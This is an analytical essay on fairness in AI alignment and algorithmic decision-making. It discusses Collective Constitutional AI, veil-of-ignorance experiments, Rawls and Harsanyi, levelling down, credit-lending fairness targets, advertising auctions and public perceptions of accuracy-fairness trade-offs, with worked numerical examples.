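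In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write the principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race with the recruitment firm's tools. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements.

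To stop the larger side from outvoting the smaller, the researchers divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group would score 0.70 and miss the cut-off of about 0.72. One supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and be included, despite having less support overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because the formula protects only those two groups. If 5% of participants shared a need that nobody else recognised, the other members of both groups could outvote them.

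The public's principles and those Anthropic used at the time overlapped by about half. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and often told the model what to avoid. The public more often said what the model should do, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their principles. On BBQ, the American test of stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles was less biased on all nine dimensions, especially disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge and school maths. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment, and BBQ would not have revealed a bias about caste. The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

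Although it was trained to follow the public's wishes, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. It also declined to give an opinion more often, probably because people had asked for impartiality.

People disagreed little about most of the statements, but agreement on principles may not last once people see actual answers. In the PRISM study, what people said they valued in a model was only weakly related to how they rated its replies. Huang and colleagues also did not ask the public what to do when principles conflict, as "be impartial" and a principle about preventing harm easily can. They left that to the model.

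### Preferences that should not count

Some raters prefer prejudiced answers. Averaging dilutes their influence if they are few, but maximin could let them decide the outcome. If group B's 0.8 came from seeing another group insulted, B would still be worst off under answer x, so maximin would still choose y.

*Position* (2026) therefore proposes setting a floor of non-negotiable requirements first, and accommodating different values only above it. This would rule out many preferences people hold. The Stanford chapter offers a way to decide which preferences to rule out, based on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own life and "nosy" preferences about other people's. A user who wants blunt answers for herself has a stronger claim than one who wants everybody else to get them. The chapter proposes overriding preferences when they harm third parties, when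 people formed them under bad conditions such as exhaustion, or when they add up to a collective harm. These grounds are sensible, but a company that applies them will also be judging its critics' preferences, so it should publish which preferences it overrides.

Sorting raters into groups raises another problem, because a reward model for "Black raters" or "conservatives" relies on those people largely agreeing. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A group's average could therefore misrepresent many of its members. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by grouping people by their choices, but their groups may not match any protected group, so Dalit women, for example, could not find out from such a system whether it served them well.

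Personalisation goes further and treats each user separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that if 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on their pooled ratings will be direct, and that some users will be in the minority on several such questions. If people split 60/40 on three unrelated questions of style, only about 22% are in the majority on all three, so the pooled model goes against the preferences of the other 78% on at least one.

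Personalisation seems clearly better for matters of style, but it is riskier when people ask about elections, vaccines or each other. Two neighbours who get different accounts of a local dispute may each be more satisfied with their answer but less able to settle the dispute. A measure of individual satisfaction would count this as a success. A shared model at least gives people the same answer to argue about, though people in the minority will reasonably ask why that answer should be the one the majority prefers.

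### The people who read the answers

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £15,750 for all 1,500 people. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who compared their finished models at least California's minimum wage, which was then $15.50 an hour. Commercial work can pay far less. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers at a contractor, Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling texts for OpenAI, including descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture. OpenAI wanted a filter that could recognise such material. Workers told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred.

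This harm would not show up in any fairness measure. Error rates cover only the people a system judges, and a reward model is trained on which answer a worker chose, not on what it was like to read both. Workers had to read such texts for hours so that the filter could protect millions of users from seeing them. Kirk and colleagues observe that the people whose feedback makes this training work do not usually share in the profits.

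Better representation can even add to the burden. A developer that wants a model to recognise caste insults should ask Dalits, but that means paying them to read insults about themselves, and the fewer it recruits, the more each has to read. Spreading the work across more people helps. Ali and colleagues deliberately used a model without safety filters, but each participant rated only five of its answers. Letting an AI model compare the answers, as in Constitutional AI, spares people more of this reading but gives them fewer chances to correct the model's judgement.

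## Choosing a rule without knowing one's own place

Anyone who knows that a rule will favour their own group has a selfish reason to call it fair. To avoid this bias, the American philosopher John Rawls proposed asking what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked people under this condition how an AI assistant should divide its help, and most chose to help the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi started from the same condition but concluded that people should choose the rule with the highest average benefit.

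### The harvesting game

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who earned a bonus for every tree harvested from their own field. Some players were randomly assigned dense fields and others sparse ones.

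Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that could add to the harvest. One principle was to "collect as many trees as possible", which sent the assistant to the dense fields. The other was to help "the players who are most disadvantaged", which sent it to the sparse fields and produced a smaller total. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

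| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants played a live video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

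An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off. If 40% of people who knew their field made that choice, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 63% of people behind the veil did. The two large studies are the best guide, and they suggest a moderate effect.

The fifth study does not support the claim that the pattern appeared in all five variations, which two of the researchers made in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). Its participants saw bar charts of the outcomes without any description of the principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality. Another possible explanation is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" shows people which answer sounds kind, and that this answer is easier to give before they know what they will lose by it. The study also had only 196 participants,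 so it may have missed a real effect.

### Fairness or self-protection?

Weidinger and colleagues think people chose to help the worst off more out of fairness than as insurance against getting the worst field themselves. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for at most 2.5%.

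These figures probably overstate the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices only after making them. Someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. The fourth study also fits the insurance explanation, because participants still favoured the worst-off position when they were the only human who could occupy it.

*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) describes a cleaner test. Participants faced two problems with the same odds and payoffs for themselves. One was a private investment, while the other also determined how wealth was spread across a group, so any difference in a person's choices reflected concern about the group. Participants fell into distinct types with different tastes for equality and total wealth, and these types were unrelated to attitudes to risk. That supports Weidinger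 and colleagues on risk, but suggests that people behind a veil will still disagree.

The harvesting studies also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the game, participants imagined another round in a new field and chose again. In the second study, some participants who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

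Weidinger and colleagues call this reflective endorsement and regard it as evidence that the veil produces more stable principles. But the two groups of choosers differed from the start. People who knew they had a sparse field and chose to help sparse fields may have been helping themselves, which would explain why they switched when their field changed. The second choice was also hypothetical and cost nobody any money.

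### More than two options

The harvesting game offered only two principles. In an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 groups agreed on this compromise, one chose maximin, one chose the highest average with no minimum, two chose a limit on inequality, and seven could not agree. Many of the people who helped the worst off in the harvesting game might therefore have preferred a guaranteed minimum had it been offered.

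Deck and colleagues repeated the older experiment with groups of AI agents in place of students. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose the compromise and none chose maximin. With Chinese models, however, 14 of 33 groups chose maximin, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents' language was changed to Spanish, 15 groups reached no agreement. A developer who consulted AI agents instead of people could get a different principle by switching models.

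There is also evidence that thinking behind a veil can sharpen disagreement. In an experiment described in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, participants who stated their moral views behind a veil became less selfish, but their judgements of fairness moved further apart because they held different ideals. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which a large share of participants rejected even the principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. People also chose differently behind a veil than when deciding for others as a planner.

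### What a majority can justify

Behind Rawls's veil, people know nothing that distinguishes them from anyone else, including their class, their talents and their idea of a good life. They would therefore all reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion, rather than settle the question by a vote. Participants in the harvesting game kept their own outlooks, and a substantial minority chose the larger harvest. The majority therefore cannot justify the other principle to that minority by claiming that they agreed to it.

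The result does support a more modest claim, that many people will accept a principle that may cost them money. This is useful to a developer who needs a rule that users will tolerate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite moral disagreement, rather than to discover the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that suitable principles may vary with the practice and local customs. The harvesting studies covered one country and one task, and Weidinger and colleagues told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like to see other applications and cultures tested.

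### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls gave three main reasons for choosing cautiously behind the veil. People there have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any position. They can secure an acceptable minimum, so they have little need to gamble for more. And some alternatives could leave them in a position they could not bear. From this he derived the difference principle, under which inequalities in goods such as income must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over this principle.

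Rawls meant this principle for the main institutions of a society, not for every individual choice. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems now belong to those institutions because they profoundly affect people's lives by helping to decide who gets credit, welfare or parole. Dividing trees in a game is very different from these decisions. Wrongful fraud investigations are more similar, but they may fall under Rawls's first principle, which requires public bodies to apply their rules impartially. If so, a government could not defend biased investigations merely by saying that the worst-off group benefited in some other way.

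Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person would then choose the rule with the highest expected benefit, which is the rule with the highest average benefit across everyone.

In a 1975 article, Harsanyi objected that following maximin leads to absurd choices. A New Yorker with a dull job would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago if taking it meant flying there, because the plane might crash. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* makes a related criticism, that Rawls's conclusion depends on pessimism and an aversion to risk. A Rawlsian can reply that the New Yorker chooses the risk for herself and knows it is small, whereas a society that maximises the average imposes losses on some people for the sake of gains that go to other people.

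The priority view lies between the two. Under this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worst off. Like maximin, it ranks outcomes by how well off people are and gives no weight to the gap between them in itself.

### Three ways to share wrongful flags

These theories give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud. It has 1,000 innocent applicants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The office can choose among three settings that all catch the same number of real frauds.

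| Wrongful flags per 100 innocent people in A and B | People in A flagged | People in B flagged | Total | Rule that chooses this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 45 | 15 | 60 | Lowest total |
| 15 and 15 | 135 | 15 | 150 | Strict equality |
| 8 and 10 | 72 | 10 | 82 | Maximin |

Harsanyi's impartial person has a 6% chance of a wrongful flag under the 5/15 setting, 8.2% under 8/10 and 15% under 15/15, so he chooses 5/15. Someone who applies maximin to the groups compares each setting's worse rate and chooses 8/10. Strict equality requires 15/15, although an authority that tolerated a gap of two percentage points could also accept 8/10.

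The priority view could choose either 5/15 or 8/10. Moving from 5/15 to 8/10 spares five people in B and burdens 27 more in A, so it is worthwhile only if sparing someone in B matters more than 5.4 times as much as sparing someone in A. That might be true if people in B are so poor that a delayed payment means they can't buy food, but it is hard to justify if the groups are about equally well off. The choice also depends on group size, because 8/10 would burden fewer people in total if B made up more than 37.5% of innocent applicants.

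Maximin gives less guidance if the office applies it to individuals. The worst-off person in each row is someone wrongly flagged, and a wrongful flag is just as bad for a person in A as for a similar person in B. So all three settings leave the worst-off person in the same position, and 5/15 puts the fewest people in that position. The case for 8/10 depends on treating unequal risk as a burden in itself. That is reasonable when members of a group live in fear of investigation, but it needs a separate argument.

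### What the office owes the people it burdens

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. They reject two common views of alignment, that an AI system should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved or adequately addresses the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They argue that developers should align systems with principles that come from a fair process.

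That proposal does not choose a setting, but it does require the office to have something to say to each group:

- Under 5/15, innocent people in B are three times as likely to be flagged. The office can tell them that reducing their risk would put many more people in A under investigation. Since it wrongly flags 22 fewer people than under 8/10, it should use the time saved to clear people in B quickly and compensate those it has harmed.
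- Under 8/10, everyone in A faces three extra percentage points of risk so that everyone in B can face five fewer. The office can tell people in A that B's complaint against 5/15 is larger than theirs against 8/10, and that A still has the lower risk. This is more convincing if B already suffers from suspicion elsewhere.
- Under 15/15, the office flags 90 more people in A than under 5/15, and nobody in B is better off. It can point to the equal rates, but it has nothing else to offer those 90 people.

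Victims and taxpayers would have claims too if the settings caught different numbers of frauds, as with the police threshold for face searches.

The strength of a claim may matter as well as the number of claimants. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, Broome recommends a lottery, because it gives everyone a chance. An office with 50 investigators and 100 equally doubtful applications could draw lots instead of relying on tiny differences in the scores. The number of investigations would not change, but the same people would be less likely to be picked every year.

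### Levelling down

The 15/15 setting is an example of levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off to reach equality while nobody gains. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, used the idea against people who think inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, he argued, it would be better in one respect if everyone who can see went blind, because the sighted and the blind would then be equal. Parfit thought this showed the appeal of the priority view, under which such a change is not good in any respect.

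Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down by default. This is partly because an instruction to shrink the gap between two error rates does not specify which rate to change. Improving results for the worse-off group may require better data or a better model, but a program can also narrow the gap by making more mistakes on the other group.

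Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Zietlow and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on image classifiers and found that many reduced accuracy for every group, including the one that already had the worst results. The gap closed because the better-served groups lost more. Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied software that reads chest X-rays and found that methods that equalized performance between groups did so by worsening it for all of them. Patients whose illnesses the software now misses are not helped by its missing illnesses equally often in other groups.

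Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so the blindness in Parfit's example is better in one respect but still terrible overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin defends this view by pointing out that people accept other values that need not benefit anyone. Many think it would be bad for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, even if no other arrangement would make anyone better off.

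Equality can also have practical benefits that the table leaves out. If the software wrongly flags 15% of the majority as well as 15% of the minority, the office will get complaints from 135 people in A and may replace the software sooner. The minority might then gain from the 15/15 setting after all. But this is a prediction about politics, and 90 more people in A would be wrongly flagged even if the office never improved anything.

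Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for each group and raising the groups that fall below it. In the example, a limit of ten wrongful flags per 100 innocent people would rule out both 5/15 and 15/15. A developer could still level down to some extent, by meeting the standard for one group while letting results for the others worsen towards it. Developers should therefore also have to explain any loss to a group that already met the standard.

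### When a group loses from its own protection

A fairness target can also harm the group it is meant to help. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to borrowers after a bank has approved them. In a simulation based on American credit scores, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

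75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only when p is above 80%. Applicants between the two thresholds would gain on average from a loan that the bank does not want to make.

A target that pushes the bank to lend to those people helps them, but a stricter target may push it further. Suppose 100 people in a disadvantaged group apply for loans. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. The bank approves 60% of applicants from another group and has to approve the same share of this one.

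| Loans to the group | Expected defaults | Expected change in the group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the bank's own choice | 1 | +525 |
| 30, everyone above two thirds | 7 | +675 |
| 60, equal approval rates | 22 | −450 |

The bank has met its target, but the group's credit is worse than if the bank had made no loans, so the group's members will find it harder to borrow next time. Liu and colleagues showed that requiring equal approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay, can improve a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them.

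The calculation does not count against fairness targets in general, because a credit score is only part of a person's welfare. A loan that ends in default may still have paid for two years of college. It also assumes that the bank knows each applicant's chance of repayment. Liu and colleagues found that targets do better when the bank's measurements are poor, as they may be for people with short credit histories.

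*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which rules meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) describe one way this can happen. Suppose a bank must ensure that the same share of approved borrowers repays in each group. Everyone in the first group has an 80% chance of repaying. In the second, half have an 80% chance and half have a 95% chance. If the bank lends to everyone in the first group, it can lend in the second only to people with an 80% chance, so it has to turn away the borrowers most likely to repay. An auditor who checked only the repayment rates of approved borrowers would find the two groups equal.

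### Who pays for a balanced advertisement?

Baumann also treats online advertising as a case where fairness involves trade-offs, since platforms influence who hears about jobs and housing. The French finding about Facebook's job advertisements showed how uneven their reach can be. Prices cause some of this unevenness. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement for science and technology careers that was meant for both sexes, and over 20% more men than women saw it. They attributed this to competition between advertisers. Others pay more to reach women, so a system that keeps costs down will show the advertisement to more men.

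A small example shows who might lose out if this is corrected. An employer has $900 to spend, and it costs one cent to show the advertisement to a man and two cents to show it to a woman. The cheapest plan reaches 90,000 men and no women. If the platform requires equal numbers, the same money reaches 30,000 of each. That means 30,000 more women and 60,000 fewer men see the advertisement, and the employer reaches a third fewer people overall. The platform could instead charge the employer one cent for women too and bear part of the cost itself. If it has to show fewer shampoo advertisements to make room, the shampoo company also loses out.

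These costs may be small in real auctions, where the starting imbalance is rarely so extreme. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) designed an auction that keeps each advertiser's audience balanced and tested it on bidding data from Yahoo. They achieved equal coverage with a minor loss of revenue for the platform and a small change in the number of people each advertiser reached. But an average over all advertisers could hide a larger loss for a small employer, or for one hiring for a job that few people in one group want.

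### What people call fair

Most people outside philosophy seem willing to give up some accuracy for equality, but only a limited amount. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or health care. One ignored group membership and was more accurate, while the other made errors more equal between groups. People chose the more equal algorithm 53.5% of the time overall, 65% of the time when it was five percentage points less accurate, and 39% of the time when it was 20 points less accurate.

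The answers also depended on who was asked. Democrats had an estimated 66% chance of choosing the more equal algorithm, compared with 33% for Republicans. The chance was 62% for women and 49% for men, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for white participants. Political views had mattered very little behind the veil in the harvesting game. The veil may explain the difference, but that study also took place in Britain and concerned trees, which are much less politically charged than race or sex.

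In a second study, Mourali and colleagues gave 594 people numbers about loans. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the more equal one wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. Support for the more equal algorithm fell from 83% when it was two points less accurate to 15% when it was 15 points less accurate. Since it wrongly refused 15% of qualified people in every version, its extra mistakes must have been loans to people who would not repay. The researchers told participants that lower accuracy would hurt the bank's profits, but the borrowers who defaulted would also have been harmed, as in the study by Liu and colleagues.

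People's judgements can also be hard to defend. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B. Across the questions where the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the unequal system the highest average rating, although its lead was clearest over the system that gave both races the average of the two accuracies.

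Someone who thinks a system with 83% for both groups harms A for the sake of equality could reasonably prefer 88% for A and 78% for B. That reason doesn't apply to the system with 88% for both, which helps B and harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a natural starting point and disliked departures from it. The general public might answer differently, since most participants had some training in machine learning and only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the conditions for inclusion.

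Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let each of 26 people without AI expertise choose which characteristics a credit-rating system should be fair across, how to measure fairness for each one, and how large a gap between groups to allow. Their choices went well beyond the characteristics protected by law. They used different measures for different characteristics and generally set stricter limits than experts do, and some wanted to design their own measures. A bank could not meet all 26 sets of demands at once, and several would probably conflict. It could still use them to find groups that its own tests had missed, and tell applicants which demands it had rejected and why.
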